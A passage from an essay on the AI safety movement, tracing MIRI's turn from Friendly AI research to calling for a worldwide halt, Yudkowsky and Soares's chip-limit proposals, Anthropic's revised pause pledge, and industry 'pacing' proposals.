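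Defenders of the companies say it is better for AI to come from people who worry about it than from a hedge fund or an advertising business. This argument is strongest if the worried people stay in charge. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee AGI. The board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX. Musk was a member, and a few months later he helped start a competitor. In 2026 the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind. By his account, he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

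### From building Friendly AI to asking for a halt

MIRI itself never built anything resembling a superintelligence. For most of the 2010s its researchers worked on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason, hoping that someone could later use it to design a safe AI. In 2020 the institute announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By early 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI more capable than people.

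Yudkowsky had made the demand in public the year before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. Although he had been unwilling to suppress even nanotechnology in 2000, he now called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, to be lowered as methods improved, and he wanted countries to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

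*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a more detailed proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor all large collections of advanced chips. They suggest a safe threshold of eight of the best chips of 2024, so owning nine without supervision would be a crime. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful or efficient AI methods, since better methods let people do more with fewer chips. These rules would put an end to companies like the one Yudkowsky once helped Hassabis fund. They would also restrict thousands of scientists who have no interest in superintelligence, and might be impossible to enforce.

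Michael Vassar, who used to run the Singularity Institute, told Davis and Metz that the book is for the general public because ordinary people responded more sensibly than the elite. He said cab drivers could see at once that humanity should not make itself extinct, while educated people wondered whether extinction was just the cycle of life. Vassar has an obvious interest in believing this, but appealing to the public is a remarkable change for a movement that had spent years addressing unusually clever people, some of whom went on to found AI companies.

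The change is also some evidence against goal displacement. If working on AI had become MIRI's real purpose, it would have found a reason to continue its research, as other laboratories have. Instead, it gave priority to a policy that would forbid most of the field. MIRI still depends on AI for its importance, however, and campaigning against a technology can become as comfortable a career as building it. Its critics would have a better case if governments agreed to a halt and MIRI then found a new reason to grow.

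### Could someone who loved AI ask for this?

A person can call for a halt to AI development and still value AI as an end in itself. Someone who valued a good superintelligence for its own sake could want to stop companies from making a bad one, especially if he thought they would never get a second chance. But calling for a halt is inconsistent with the young Yudkowsky's admiration for a superintelligence that exterminated humanity, because anyone who still felt that way would have no reason to object to the machines Yudkowsky now expects.

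In the TIME article he also said that, if he could write the laws himself, he might allow one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and medicine and never to the point where they could talk or plan. He would give up even this if it complicated the ban. So he would keep a narrow tool for curing diseases, give up AIs with minds, and look to more intelligent humans for the other benefits. Someone who valued AI as an end in itself would not be content with that.

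Many calls for a halt are conditional. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a condition does not by itself show that AI is still the goal and only the timetable has changed. A regulator who bans a drug until trials show it to be safe may be content if it never reaches the market. To know whether superintelligence remains someone's goal, we would have to ask whether they would be sorry if the condition were never met, and why.

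Yudkowsky would probably be sorry, but he would miss the future without death or disease that he once expected a friendly superintelligence to bring. If smarter humans achieved that future themselves in three hundred years, he would have lost very little that he has said he wants, apart from the lives of the people who died before then.

### Pacing instead of stopping

The companies have adopted some of the movement's language. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading developers believe they have reached the singularity, which it defines as the point where machines begin to speed up their own evolution. Hassabis says we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He has also asked for an American standards body to oversee frontier laboratories, modelled on the one that brokers fund to regulate themselves.

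Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not make its systems safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Although a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one, the pledge was meant for exactly the case in which stopping would hurt the company. In a close race, hardly any company has a significant lead.

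*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

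Outside evaluators can usefully tell the public how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. The parts of Amodei's plan that would slow it down depend on rivals and governments. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, based on data that ran to late October, more than a month after the essay.

Supporters of pacing and of halting also expect different outcomes from AI. Amodei wants society to have time to prepare for a technology that he is building and expects to be enormously beneficial. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build it by any method now known, however slowly. If superintelligence kills whoever makes it, a slower approach only postpones the deaths, unless people use the extra years to learn something useful or decide to stop.
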